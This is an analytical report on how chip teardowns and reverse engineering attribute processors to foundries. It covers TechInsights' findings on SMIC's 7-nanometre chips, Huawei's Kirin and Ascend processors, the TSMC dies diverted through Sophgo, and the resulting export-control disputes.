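The style of the standard cells is less useful for identifying the designer. Foundries or specialist suppliers usually provide the cells, so many customers use the same ones. The designer mainly chooses the mix of cells. TSMC's N6 offers compact cells with two fins per transistor and faster, larger cells with three. MediaTek used the compact ones in the G99 to keep the die small and cheap. But Ahmad and Wagner found only one cell library in the Kirin 9030, so there was no mix to compare. Some large designers draw their own special cells. An unusual cell that appeared in two chips would be a good clue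 that they share a designer, though finding it takes an electron microscope.

### Recovering the full circuit

The most expensive method is to recover the netlist, a list of every logic gate and the connections between them. The laboratory strips the die one layer at a time and images each layer in overlapping tiles. Software stitches the tiles together by matching the overlaps, then adjusts the whole mosaic so that small errors don't build up. It then stacks the layers, aligning them by points that neighbouring layers share.

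Next, the software labels each part of the image as a wire, a vertical connection, a transistor gate or background. Simple programs use brightness. Newer ones use neural networks, which need many hand-labelled images and often work badly on chips they weren't trained on. Software can catch some mistakes by flagging impossible features, such as a wire narrower than the design rules allow. It can then trace the wires from layer to layer to find what they connect.

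The software finds the cells that the wires connect by matching them against its reference pictures. Fyrbiak and colleagues explain that an analyst has to work out the function of each type of cell by hand only once. For example, a cell with two n-type transistors in series and two p-type transistors in parallel is a NAND gate. The finished netlist has no signal names, module boundaries or hierarchy.

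The analyst then groups the gates by function. Gates with many connections between them probably belong to the same block, and 32 storage cells that share a control signal probably hold one 32-bit number. Software can compare a group with a library of known circuits, and can sometimes prove mathematically that the group performs a particular operation, such as addition. People still have to work out what the whole chip does.

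In a 2026 survey covering two decades of growth in the field, Karadağ and colleagues found no fully automatic way to carry out these steps, and they expect people to go on correcting the recognition results by hand. Almost all methods for analysing netlists assume an error-free netlist, but recovery from a real chip doesn't produce one. The Kirin 9000 has 15.3 billion transistors, according to Yole Group. If only a tenth were in four-transistor gates, software that misread one gate in a million would still get about 380 wrong.

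The published work is also well behind current chips. None of the surveyed papers covers gate-all-around transistors, which have begun to replace the fin type. A 2021 paper in the survey's bibliography describes extracting the transistors and lowest-level connections of a 14-nanometre device, a generation older than SMIC's 7-nanometre processes. The survey compares papers by process node rather than number of gates, so it doesn't establish the largest circuit anyone has recovered.

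Published results are hard to check. Karadağ and colleagues tried to reproduce the main results of papers that had released tools or data, and succeeded for seven of the 18 that had working tools and testable results. Those seven are only 4 percent of the 187 papers in the survey, but most of the 187 had released nothing to test. Most of the failures came from missing data or evaluation tools, so they don't show that the original findings were wrong.

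Identifying a chip's designer seldom requires a netlist, because analysts usually need to know only whether the chip belongs to a known family, and they can often tell that from a photograph of its floorplan. A netlist is more useful in a patent dispute or a search for a hidden malicious circuit, where the exact logic matters.

Comparing circuits could also help identify a designer who removed the markings, rearranged the blocks and relied heavily on licensed cores. The analyst could focus on one distinctive part, such as a section of the AI processor, instead of the whole die. The analyst would have to compare what the circuits compute, because design software may use different gates for the same function when it prepares a layout for a new process.

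## The SMIC 7-nanometre findings, 2022 to 2024

Between 2022 and 2024, TechInsights examined five processors to find out which foundry had made them and on which process. It attributed four to SMIC and one to TSMC. The firm sells its full reports, so the public has to judge these findings from short summaries, a few measurements and what others have since published about the same processes.

### The MinerVa mining chip

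The earliest finding, published in July 2022, concerned MinerVa's Bitcoin-mining processor, which TechInsights bought on the open market. According to SemiAnalysis, MinerVa had said the chip was in production from July 2021. The die was small, at 4.6 by 4.2 millimetres, and each mining machine contained 360 of them.

TechInsights' *SMIC 7nm technology found in MinerVa Bitcoin Miner* called the miner's chip the most advanced product the firm had seen from SMIC. The product brief, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *China's SMIC Shipping 7nm Chips, Reportedly Copied TSMC's Tech*, said that "initial images suggest it is a close copy of TSMC 7nm process technology". This was easy to believe because TSMC had sued SMIC for copying its processes in 2002 and again in 2006.

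A mining chip repeats one calculation and needs very little memory. TechInsights' definition of a "true 7nm" process required both small logic cells and small memory cells. The firm expected to find only the logic in this chip, so it described the product as a possible stepping stone to a true 7-nanometre process. Its follow-up, *Comparison confirms that SMIC reaches 7nm without access to western equipment*, sounded more certain but was about the same chip, which probably had no such memory cells to measure.

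A chip this small is also weak evidence that SMIC could make larger ones. In the simplest model of yield, the share of dies that work is e^(−A × D), where A is the die's area and D is the number of fatal defects per unit area. If there were one such defect per square centimetre, 82 percent of dies the size of MinerVa's would work, but only 34 percent of dies the size of the Kirin 9000S, the phone processor SMIC made next. TechInsights also pointed out that mining chips are less sensitive than most to variation between transistors.

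Analysts also could not tell from the chip how many SMIC was making. SemiAnalysis wrote that SMIC had started "mass production", while TechInsights called the same chip a low-volume product and Abt expected SMIC's capacity to be very limited. He based this on the difficulty of making 7-nanometre chips without EUV, not on a measurement.

### Was it a 7-nanometre process?

SMIC had not explicitly claimed a 7-nanometre process. Gu (2020), in *SMIC Graduating from 14nm to Something Sort of Akin to 7nm*, said reports that SMIC had such a process were incorrect and attributed them to the company's habit of comparing N+1 with its rivals' 7-nanometre processes. When TechInsights identified the MinerVa chip's process as N+1, other analysts asked whether "7 nm" was the right name for it.

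In *Does SMIC have 7nm and if so, what does it mean*, Jones (2022) set out the evidence for and against SMIC having a 7nm process. He gave few exact dimensions, because TechInsights sells them, but compared SMIC's dimensions with those of other processes.

| Feature of N+1 | Comparison | Points towards |
|---|---|---|
| Fin pitch | Larger than in TSMC's 10 nm process | 10 nm |
| Gate pitch | Same as in TSMC's 10 nm process | 10 nm |
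| M2 pitch | Same as in TSMC's 10 nm process | 10 nm |
| Cell height | 6 tracks, against 8.25 for TSMC and 8.75 for Samsung at 10 nm | 7 nm |
| Break between cells | One gate pitch wide, which TSMC adopted only in N7+ | 7 nm |
| Logic density | 89 million transistors per mm², similar to the first 7 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung | 7 nm |

A track is one M2 pitch, so a six-track cell is six M2 pitches high. SMIC could reach a 7-nanometre density with 10-nanometre spacings because its cells were shorter. With the same gate and metal pitches as TSMC's 10-nanometre process, a 6-track cell is 27 percent shorter than an 8.25-track cell, so about 38 percent more cells fit in the same area. The narrower break also saves space between cells.

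The diffusion break is the weakest evidence for calling the process 7-nanometre. Jones notes that Samsung used the narrow version at 10 nanometres, dropped it at 7 and brought it back at 5, so it doesn't identify a generation. Cell height and density are better evidence, but they are not independent, since the short cell is the main reason for the high density.

Jones concluded that N+1 was a 7-nanometre "class" process, as did TechInsights. Clarke's *SMIC process is 7nm, says Tech Insights* quotes the firm as placing SMIC in the 7-nanometre group by the height and width of its cells, while acknowledging that its pitches were more relaxed. Clarke objected that the public documents gave no M1 pitch, one of the key dimensions of a process. This was a fair complaint about what outsiders could check, but an M1 pitch would not have settled the argument. The two sides mostly agreed on the measurements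 and differed over whether a node name should describe the finest lines or the number of transistors that fit.

The same measurements suggest that SMIC's process was not a "close copy" of TSMC's first 7-nanometre process. SMIC's pitches were larger, and it used a narrow break that TSMC's process lacked. Jones saw many differences, though he allowed that SMIC might have adopted elements of TSMC's process. TechInsights' later comparison found many similarities, so some borrowing is plausible. TechInsights also noted that SMIC had moved from 14 to 7 nanometres in two years, while TSMC had taken three (from 16) and Samsung five. SMIC could have saved time by hiring TSMC's engineers, by studying TSMC's chips or because other companies had done it first, and the finished structure doesn't show which.

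SMIC's large gate pitch suggested to Jones that the company was still struggling to make narrow contacts with low electrical resistance and thin insulation beside the gate. He expected SMIC to shrink its pitches next, perhaps in 2023, to match those of TSMC's first 7-nanometre process.

### The Kirin 9000S

Huawei began selling the Mate 60 Pro at the end of August 2023 without giving details of its processor. TechInsights worked with Bloomberg to obtain the phone, according to *Huawei Mate 60 Pro confirmed to use Chinese made chips* (2023). Hutcheson writes in *Huawei Strikes Back* that it reached TechInsights' Ottawa offices less than a week after it went on sale in China. The team stripped away the epoxy and found a new processor, the Kirin 9000S.

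TechInsights said it attributed the chip to SMIC from "various identifying features on the die". Its initial laboratory results showed a process more advanced than SMIC's 14-nanometre one, but with larger dimensions than TechInsights had seen in 5-nanometre chips. The team then measured the gate pitch, the fin pitch and the pitches of the lower wiring layers, and concluded that the process was 7-nanometre. It identified the process as N+2, SMIC's second of that class.

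The public summary doesn't list the identifying features or give any pitches. Hutcheson calls the features SMIC's "fingerprints" without describing them. Outsiders in September 2023 therefore had to take the attribution largely on trust.

Later measurements make the attribution to SMIC easier to defend against the most plausible alternative, that Huawei had used old 7-nanometre stock from TSMC. The gate pitch is about 63 nanometres in SMIC's N+2 and 57 in TSMC's N6, a difference well beyond Ahmad and Wagner's measurement errors. This rules out N6, and also N7+ if it has the same gate pitch.

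N+2 only partly fulfilled Jones's forecast. If N+1 had the same cell height as N+2, and if Jones calculated density in the usual way, his figure of 89 million implies a gate pitch of about 66 nanometres for N+1. On those assumptions, SMIC had reduced the pitch by only about 3 nanometres by 2023. It reached 57 nanometres in 2025 with N+3, the process used for the Kirin 9030.

TechInsights said that features on the die pointed to SMIC. The size of the die was a separate finding, although some press reports said that it had identified SMIC. TechInsights had published the size, 107 square millimetres against 105 for the TSMC-made Kirin 9000, directly before its statement about the features. Any foundry can make a die of 107 square millimetres, because the area depends on how much circuitry the designer includes as well as on how small the foundry can make it.

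The difference of 2 square millimetres is also smaller than the gap between two ways of measuring the same die. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, n+2) Transistor Characterization Analysis* gives the area of the Kirin 9000S as 107.4 square millimetres inside the seal ring (10.50 by 10.23 millimetres) and 110.8 square millimetres for the whole die (10.66 by 10.39 millimetres).

The similar sizes suggest that Huawei had to give something up. By the usual formula, N+2 holds about 93 million transistors per square millimetre and TSMC's N5 about 138 million. A Kirin 9000S with the same mix of circuits as the Kirin 9000 would therefore have about 69 percent as many transistors (1.02 × 93 / 138). The Kirin 9000S's AI processor has one larger core instead of the Kirin 9000's two, which is consistent with this estimate.

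The later reports described the process in more detail. The transistor report covers the electrical behaviour of n-type and p-type transistors in one of the processor cores. It also lists six-track cells, the narrow break between cells and 13 metal layers, 12 of copper and the top one of aluminium. The six tracks agree with Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions, since the cell height of 252 nanometres is six times the M2 pitch of 42 nanometres.

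TechInsights also compiled a spreadsheet of hundreds of manufacturing steps that could produce the chip, and *HiSilicon Kirin 9000s (SMIC 7nm, N+2) Process Flow (Full) Analysis* adds a three-dimensional simulation of them. SMIC may have used a different sequence.

The most important addition in the Kirin 9000S was embedded memory cells, which the MinerVa mining chip probably lacked. With them, N+2 met TechInsights' stricter definition of a 7-nanometre process. The Kirin 9000S also showed that a single chip is a poor basis for predicting what a foundry will do next. After examining the MinerVa chip, TechInsights had thought that US restrictions on design software and on Arm's optimised processor layouts might severely limit the range of 7-nanometre chips SMIC could make. About a year later, SMIC was making a complete phone processor.

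### Responses to the finding

Neither Huawei nor SMIC confirmed the finding. Huawei declined to comment to one publication. Neither company immediately replied to Reuters, according to Tanna and Cherney's *Teardown of Huawei's new phone shows China's chip breakthrough*.

US officials were cautious about the chip. CNN (2023) reported that Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, wanted more information about its "character and composition". The Commerce Department referred to a "purported 7nm chip" in a statement quoted in WTTL's *All Eyes on Phones*. Months later Alan Estevez, the official in charge of export controls, still told lawmakers, "We'll assume that it was SMIC". According to Air Freight News' *SMIC 'potentially' broke law if it made Huawei chip, US says*, he cited press reporting and declined to discuss any investigation.

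Officials also played down the chip's importance. Thea Kendler of the Commerce Department testified that it performed worse than what Huawei had years earlier, according to van Gerven's *Official*. The comparison is plausible, since Huawei's flagship chip of 2020 used a more advanced TSMC process. BNN Bloomberg's *Sullivan Vows in Beijing Trip to Stay Course on China Chip Curbs* (2024) reports that US officials called the phone underwhelming and more of a propaganda tool. None of this contradicted TechInsights, which had identified the process but had not claimed that the chip was fast.

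### Yield and volume

The main dispute was over how many chips SMIC could make. In September 2023 Gina Raimondo, the commerce secretary, told a House committee that the government had no evidence that China could manufacture 7-nanometre chips "at scale", according to the House transcript. Estevez later called SMIC's process "low-yield". The teardown could not confirm or refute either claim, because faulty dies never leave the factory and a phone bought in a shop contains one that works.

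Sales are better evidence of volume. Fortune (2024) reported that Huawei sold 1.6 million Mate 60 Pro phones in the six weeks after launch. A 300-millimetre wafer has room for fewer than 600 dies of this size, so SMIC must have processed at least 2,700 wafers for those phones. If only half the dies worked, it needed about 5,300. Sales set a minimum for production, but calculating the yield also requires the number of wafers. A foundry with a poor yield can still fill its orders if it has enough machines and someone is willing to pay for the defective dies.

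iFixit's *Huawei's Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China's Semiconductor Ambitions* argues from the opposite direction. The repair company took shortages of the Mate 60 and its successor as a sign that N+2's yield was too low to meet demand. That is possible, but a foundry with a good yield and too few machines would also cause shortages, and iFixit itself mentions that Huawei had trouble buying memory for its phones.

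### Equipment and export law

The finding was also incomplete evidence of a breach of US export rules. PhoneArena's *Mystery solved as report tells us which chip powers Huawei's Mate 70 series* reports that, from 2020, foundries that used American equipment could not ship advanced chips to Huawei. A breach therefore required that SMIC made the chip, that Huawei received it, and that American equipment was used in making it. TechInsights supplied evidence for the first two but could not for the third because, as Abt had acknowledged of the MinerVa chip, a teardown cannot identify the machines used.

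The House Foreign Affairs Committee inferred that the chip "almost certainly required the use of U.S. origin technology", as quoted by Xie (2023) in *US Commerce Secretary Vows 'Strongest Action' on Huawei Chip Issue*. Bloomberg later reported that SMIC had relied heavily on machines from the American firms Applied Materials and Lam Research and the Dutch firm ASML, all exported before the relevant curbs. Estevez agreed that SMIC had obtained its tools before they were controlled. Asked whether SMIC had broken US law, he answered "potentially, yes".

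This evidence also undermines the title of TechInsights' 2022 follow-up, which claimed that SMIC had reached 7 nanometres "without access to western equipment & technologies". The text of the page makes the much weaker claim that SMIC lacked access to the most advanced equipment. The chip's structure could not have supported the claim in the title.

Late in 2023, the Commerce Department sent dozens of letters suspending American suppliers' permission to sell to SMIC's most advanced plant, according to *US targets China's top chipmaking plant after Huawei Mate 60 Pro* (Alper and Freifeld, 2024). The Japan Times (2024) identifies the plant as SMIC South. The teardown had not identified a plant, so officials must have used other information to choose their target.

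### The Kirin 9010 and 9020

Huawei's next flagship phones, the Pura 70 series, went on sale in April 2024 with a new processor, the Kirin 9010, which raised the question of whether SMIC had moved beyond N+2. iFixit's team in Shenzhen opened one of the phones with help from Reuters and found the code Hi36A0 GFCV121 on the processor's package. The Kirin 9000S is marked Hi36A0 GFCV120, and iFixit treated the near-match as a sign that the new chip was a revision of the 9000S.

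A package code is poor evidence of the foundry, since Huawei had already kept the code Hi36A0 when it moved from TSMC to SMIC. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* also noted the similar markings, but relied on technical analysis to attribute the chip to N+2 "with high confidence". iFixit's teardown did not independently confirm the process, because it looked at the outside of the package and cited TechInsights' view.

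iFixit still expected SMIC to reach the equivalent of TSMC's 5-nanometre process by the end of 2024 or soon after. Rumours about Huawei's next flagship, the Mate 70, were in the same vein. They promised a "Kirin 9100" made on a 5-nanometre process, or in PhoneArena's account a 6-nanometre one. TechInsights opened a Mate 70 Pro+ and found a Kirin 9020 made on N+2. According to the passage that Sohail quotes, the smallest features, the wiring stack and the critical dimensions were the same as in the Kirin 9000S.

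This test was easier than the first because TechInsights now had known N+2 chips for comparison, and a new process would probably have changed several dimensions at once, as N+3 later did. The match therefore justified rejecting the rumour about this chip.

The die had grown by 15 percent, which must be relative to the Kirin 9010, as Sohail states. Savov and Wu (2024), in *Huawei's new Mate 70 phone shows its chip advances are stalling*, compare it with "last year's model", which would mean the Kirin 9000S, but Tom's Hardware's *Huawei sticks to 7nm for latest processor as China's chip advancements stall* gives the new die's area as 136.6 square millimetres, at least 23 percent more than that of the 9000S. A 15 percent increase would put the 9010's die at about 119 square millimetres. Huawei had thus enlarged its phone processor twice on the same process. Adding circuitry this way is expensive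 because fewer dies fit on each wafer and each is more likely to contain a defect.

Alexandra Noguera, an analyst at TechInsights, told Bloomberg that the chip would be slower, use more power and have a lower yield than a 2019 design made on TSMC's 7-nanometre EUV process. Her comment about yield is an expert's expectation, because yield, unlike speed and power, can't be tested on a working phone.

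"Stalling" was a reasonable description of Huawei's products at the end of 2024. The finding was weaker evidence that SMIC had stalled, because SMIC could have had a newer process in development, or one whose yield was still too low for a phone. A year later, a phone with a chip made on SMIC's N+3 process was on sale.

### The Kirin 9006C

Between its teardowns of the Mate 60 and the Pura 70, TechInsights examined the Kirin 9006C, a 5-nanometre laptop chip that rumours had attributed to SMIC. If the rumours had been right, SMIC would have advanced a full process generation within months of the Kirin 9000S.

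TechInsights took apart the laptop, a Qingyun L540, for Bloomberg. Bloomberg Law's *Huawei Teardown Shows 5nm Chip Made in Taiwan, Not China* (2024), published on 5 January, reported that TSMC had made the chip in 2020. TechInsights' *Huawei Qingyun L540 Laptop* confirms this "with high confidence". The firm found that the chip had the same wiring stack and process as the Kirin 9000.

TechInsights identified the foundry by comparing the chip with the Kirin 9000, which it could do quickly because it had already analysed the Kirin 9000. Finding 5-nanometre dimensions would not have been enough, because a new SMIC process might have had similar ones.

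## The Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C findings

Analysts and journalists also mistakenly attributed a TSMC-made die in Huawei's Ascend 910B accelerator to SMIC. The Kirin 9006C was left over from before the export controls, but TSMC made this die after they took effect. It had continued to fill another customer's orders for dies that ended up in Ascend accelerators.

### The original Ascend 910 and its successor

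Huawei launched the first Ascend 910 in 2019. TSMC openly made the chip's main die on N7+, the EUV process it ran for Huawei, and this origin is undisputed. TechInsights' *Huawei Ascend 910 AI Processor Digital Floorplan Analysis* names the same process and gives the chip's code as Hi1980-RTCV100.

The package holds several kinds of silicon. According to a company profile by TechInsights, the compute die, which does the AI arithmetic, covers 456 square millimetres and contains 32 of Huawei's DaVinci cores. A second die, called Nimbus, handles input and output and was probably made on an older 12- or 16-nanometre process. Stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each made of several memory dies, sit beside them. When people ask who made an Ascend chip, they usually mean the compute die.

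TSMC stopped supplying Huawei in September 2020. The 910B had appeared in servers by 2022, according to a think tank cited in Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC*, so most observers assumed that SMIC made it. They were less sure which SMIC process it used. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* says N+1, while the same site's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* mentions reports of N+2.

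The best public evidence at that stage came from the photographer Kurnal, who published pictures of the 910 and 910B compute dies. The last row of the table gives the total die area divided by the number of cores, so it also includes the parts of the die outside the cores.

| | Ascend 910 | Ascend 910B |
|---|---|---|
| Dimensions (mm) | 14.6 × 31.25 | 21.32 × 31.22 |
| Area (mm²) | 456 | 666 |
| DaVinci cores | 32 | 25 |
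| Die area per core (mm²) | 14.3 | 26.6 |

The new die was 46 percent larger and had fewer cores. Tom's Hardware considered two explanations: SMIC's process packed transistors less densely than TSMC's, or Huawei had enlarged the cores. It called the second unlikely without giving a reason.

The densities suggest that a change of foundry alone doesn't explain the larger cores. Jones put SMIC's N+1 at 89 million transistors per square millimetre, and Ahmad and Wagner put TSMC's N6 at 107.7 million. If N7+ is about as dense as N6, moving the same circuit to N+1 would enlarge it by about 21 percent. The area per core actually rose by 87 percent, so Huawei must have changed the design substantially whichever foundry it used. Kurnal himself thought the cores were a new type.

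The photographs were too coarse to identify the foundry. The new layout was only weak evidence of a move to SMIC, because Huawei would also have needed one if it had redesigned the cores or moved to a TSMC process without EUV.

### A TSMC die in an Atlas card

In October 2024 Bloomberg reported that TechInsights had taken apart at least one of Huawei's best accelerators and found an Ascend 910B made by TSMC. The product was an Atlas 300T A2 card that TechInsights had bought. Bloomberg's information came from unnamed people with knowledge of an unpublished report, and TechInsights declined to comment. Bloomberg gave no pitches or die size, so outsiders could check even less than they could with the Kirin 9000S.

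Better confirmation than a published pitch soon came from TSMC, which could compare the die with its own products. According to its annual report for 2024, TSMC told the US and Taiwanese authorities in October 2024 that one type of chip it had made for a customer "might have been diverted to a restricted entity". The passage doesn't name Huawei, but TSMC has never claimed that TechInsights identified the wrong foundry.

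Before Sophgo's name became public, heise online set out three possible explanations. Huawei might have been using chips stored since 2020. TSMC might still have been making chips for Huawei, directly or through another company. Or SMIC might have learned to copy TSMC's technology more exactly than anyone had expected.

A laboratory can test the third explanation, because even a close copy is likely to differ in its fins, trenches and films. It can't easily separate the first two, because a die that TSMC made in 2020 would have the same layout and pitches as one it made in 2023 from the same masks. Stock was a reasonable guess, since Huawei had bought heavily before the deadline and the Kirin 9006C had come from such stock. But Bloomberg noted that outsiders didn't know whether Huawei had designed the 910B by then, let alone ordered it.

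TSMC could settle the question because it knew which customer had ordered the die. TechInsights told TSMC about its finding before publishing, according to a Reuters report cited in Taipei Times (2024). A Taiwanese official told AFP, in an article carried by Fortune (2024), that TSMC discovered on 11 October that chips made for a "specific customer" had reached Huawei. TSMC stopped shipments to that customer and notified both governments. A foundry has the layout file for every chip it makes and can search its own orders for a match, while an outside laboratory can only compare the die with others it has seen.

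The teardown clearly prompted action, but the US government may also have had suspicions of its own. Officials from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, met TSMC in mid-October to discuss whether distributors could be passing restricted technology to China. One of Bloomberg's sources said they didn't discuss the TechInsights report.

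Both companies' denials were narrower than they sounded. TSMC said it had "not supplied to Huawei since mid-September 2020", which could be true if it supplied someone else. Huawei said it hadn't "produced any chips via TSMC" since the US tightened its rules in 2020. It also denied having launched the 910B, which is hard to reconcile with the cards on sale unless "launched" means only publicly announced. TSMC said at the time that it knew of no investigation into it, but one was under way by the following April, according to Reuters' *TSMC could face $1 billion or more fine from US probe*.

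### The order from Sophgo

The customer was Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer. People familiar with the matter told Reuters that a chip TSMC had made for Sophgo matched the one in the Ascend 910B. Sophgo had already denied any connection with Huawei in a statement on its website. TrendForce's *Huawei’s Proxy Tactics for Advanced Chips Expose New U.S. Sanctions Loophole* (2024) reports that industry sources thought a third party placed such orders and had the chips shipped to China, where the dies were to be separated and packaged as AI processors.

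TechInsights could not have learned this from the die. The name of the company that placed the order was in TSMC's records.

In November 2024 the US Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop shipping AI chips of 7 nanometres or below to China. In January 2025 it added Sophgo and other Chinese companies to the Entity List, the trade blacklist that already included Huawei. Taipei Times (2025) reports that the US also listed PowerAir, a Singapore company, after the South China Morning Post raised concerns that the company might have diverted TSMC chips to Huawei. The US also asked foundries to examine their customers more carefully.

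Whether TSMC should have noticed earlier is still disputed. Tom's Hardware doubted the TechInsights finding because, it argued, an intermediary could not have passed off a chip as complex as the 910B to TSMC as its own. heise online reasoned more cautiously that TSMC would know what kind of chip it was making, so the 910B had to differ enough from the 910 that TSMC would not recognise a design it had already manufactured. Since TSMC evidently did make the die, heise's explanation has held up better.

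Because TSMC uses American equipment, US rules require it to have a licence to make certain advanced chips for any customer in China. TSMC's defence, that a foundry can't see where its customers' chips go, therefore answers only the charge that it supplied Huawei. Lennart Heim, a researcher at the think tank RAND, told Reuters that this chip was designed for AI and that TSMC should not have made it for a company with headquarters in China. By that argument, TSMC could have identified the problem without a teardown, because it already had the chip's layout and knew where the customer was based.

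TSMC seems to have anticipated this objection. In its annual report for 2025, but not in the one for 2024, it says that foundries may be unable to independently verify the chip features or performance that some controls depend on. This argument has some merit, since a layout file doesn't show how fast the finished product will run. But a compute die of several hundred square millimetres, full of repeated arithmetic units, is hard to mistake for a phone chip.

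### Has the United States fined TSMC?

Notebookcheck's *TSMC die and Samsung memory confirmed in Huawei 910C* states that TSMC "got fined $1 billion for the leaked die", and SamMobile (2025) makes the same claim. Both draw on a Bloomberg article about the 910C that doesn't mention a fine.

The figure probably comes from the Reuters report of April 2025, in which two unnamed people said TSMC *could* face a penalty of $1 billion or more. The law allows a fine of up to twice the value of the transactions. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis estimated that Huawei obtained about $500 million worth of wafers through Sophgo, which would make $1 billion a plausible maximum for this case. Reuters said that no public action had been taken, and that the usual first step is a letter that sets out the alleged violations and gives the company 30 days to reply.

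There was still no sign of a fine in early 2026. In its annual report for 2025, TSMC says it is still answering the authorities' requests for information and names a patent dispute as its only material legal proceeding. A separate case also suggests that TSMC had not been fined. In February 2026, BIS fined the American toolmaker Applied Materials about $252 million over equipment sent to SMIC. Mondaq's *Applied Materials Enforcement Action* calls this the bureau's second-highest penalty in a case it brought alone. The bureau had fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million in 2023, so a $1 billion fine for TSMC would have put Applied Materials third at best.

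The investigation could still end in a penalty, but no billion-dollar fine had been imposed by then, so the case does not prove that a teardown led to one. The firmest legal consequences so far fell on Sophgo, through the Entity List, and on TSMC's other Chinese customers, through the November order.

### Estimating how many dies Huawei obtained

TechInsights opened one or a few cards. The estimates that Huawei obtained millions of TSMC dies come from other evidence.

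The lower figure is from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. Its report, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC*, attributes a total of "more than 2 million" dies to unnamed government officials and adds "if true". Heim gave a figure of nearly three million for the chips that matched Sophgo's design and had probably reached Huawei. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) gives more than 2.9 million.

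The two higher figures are so close that they may share a source, in which case their agreement is little evidence that either is right. Both are consistent with CSIS's figure of "more than 2 million", which is a minimum. All three figures depend on someone's knowledge of orders or shipments, while the teardown showed which design to count.

The 910C, the successor to the 910B, uses two compute dies, so two million dies are enough for one million accelerators. Industry sources told CSIS that only about 75 percent of 910Cs survive packaging, which would leave 750,000. At the same rate, 2.9 million dies would yield about 1.1 million.

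A 300-millimetre wafer has room for about 80 dies of the 910B's size, so 2.9 million working dies would take at least 36,000 wafers. Patel and colleagues conservatively estimate SMIC's total capacity for its most advanced processes at 45,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025. SMIC could therefore match the output of the diverted wafers in less than a month if it got as many good dies from each wafer as TSMC, but it almost certainly doesn't, particularly with a die this large. At 0.3 fatal defects per square centimetre, the simple yield formula predicts that 14 percent of such dies would be free of defects, though Huawei can sell some of the others with faulty cores switched off.

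### The Ascend 910C

On 25 August 2025 TechInsights (2025) announced that it had received a 910C and released its first analyses to some subscribers. The findings became public on 3 October, when Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had examined several samples and concluded that TSMC made the dies. This time TechInsights confirmed the result in a statement, so the report didn't depend on unnamed sources.

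The finding contradicted an earlier Tom's Hardware article, which said that SMIC made the 910C on N+2, that it contained only one compute die and that it "has nothing to do with TSMC". The article also claimed that the diverted dies were the original 910 design from 2019. That is unlikely, because TSMC would have been asked to make a chip it already knew was Huawei's. The research group Epoch AI gives the 910C two dies of about 665 square millimetres each, the same size as the 910B die that Kurnal photographed. If that is right, and TSMC made dies of that size, the larger layout was not a sign of SMIC's process.

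TSMC answered that the 910C appeared to be made with the die TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, "not with a more recently manufactured die or more advanced technology", and that it had since stopped making and shipping the chip. Its full reply appears in a forum repost of Bloomberg's article, *华为昇腾910C芯片被曝使用台积电、三星和SK海力士的先进组件*.

Some summaries mistook the date of the analysis for the date of manufacture. In *TechInsights Teardown*, a thread on the SemiWiki forum, KevinK posted one that said TSMC had made the dies "in October 2024". The thread's title dated them to 2020. TSMC gave neither as the date of manufacture, and 2020 conflicts with the Sophgo account. A later participant accepted the 2024 date and suggested that TSMC was turning a blind eye to Chinese orders.

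An article reposted in the same thread says the 910C has 32 cores and 84 megabytes of on-chip memory and performs 256 trillion operations a second. TechInsights published these figures for the original Ascend 910. The article treats three products with almost the same name as one, and nothing in its description would match a die photograph of the 910C.

TSMC can tell from a photograph that two dies have the same layout, but the claim in its reply that production had stopped rests on its own records. The claim is believable because TSMC had already reported the customer to two governments and had much to lose.

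### Stock that looks like current production

A 910C that left Huawei in 2025 was a new product with older dies in it. Patel and colleagues call the stockpile a "die bank", and in September 2025 they expected it to last up to nine more months. An analyst who assumed the dies were new might have recognised TSMC's process and wrongly accused TSMC of still supplying Huawei, or trusted the reports of SMIC manufacture and wrongly counted every 910C as proof of what Chinese factories could produce.

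Correctly identifying TSMC as the foundry shows that Huawei had a better supply than SMIC for a time, but it is weak evidence of how poor SMIC's supply was. In 2024 Bloomberg took the TSMC die as a sign that China was still struggling to make enough advanced chips, which may well have been true. But Huawei had paid for the TSMC dies and had every reason to use them, whether or not SMIC could have made more.

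Huawei probably sold accelerators with TSMC dies and accelerators with SMIC dies under the same names. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and they expected it to ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. They say these totals include dies from both foundries. TSMC is the only foundry named in the public teardown results, so the case for SMIC's involvement in the 910B and 910C still depends on such estimates and on what people believed about Kurnal's photograph.

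The estimates don't establish what share of the dies SMIC made. If each 910C had two compute dies and every other Ascend had one, Huawei needed about 1.97 million dies for the two years, including those for 653,000 910Cs. If a quarter of the 910Cs failed in packaging and their dies were lost, it needed about 2.4 million. A stock of 2.9 million TSMC dies could have covered either total, though Huawei didn't have to use those dies first. Finding TSMC dies in all of a few cards is consistent with TSMC having made all the dies, but also with SMIC having made a large part of them.

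TechInsights showed that TSMC made the compute dies in the Ascend 910C samples it opened. A laboratory that bought another card a few months later could find SMIC dies, and both results would be correct, so "the Ascend 910C is made by TSMC" is a poor way to report the finding.

### The memory beside the dies

The 910C samples also contained memory from South Korean firms. TechInsights found HBM2E, an older generation of high-bandwidth memory, made by Samsung in one sample and by SK Hynix in another.

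SK Hynix told Bloomberg that it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it had no business relationship with the companies named in the US rules. As with TSMC, these statements don't rule out sales to a third party that passed the goods on.

Patel and colleagues believe this is what happened. They estimate that Samsung sold 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, seven million of them between 2 December 2024, when the US announced new controls, and 31 December, the deadline for full compliance. Including stacks from other sources, they put China's total at 13 million, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs at about eight stacks each. These are market estimates, and the teardown supports only the claim that at least one 910C contained Samsung memory.

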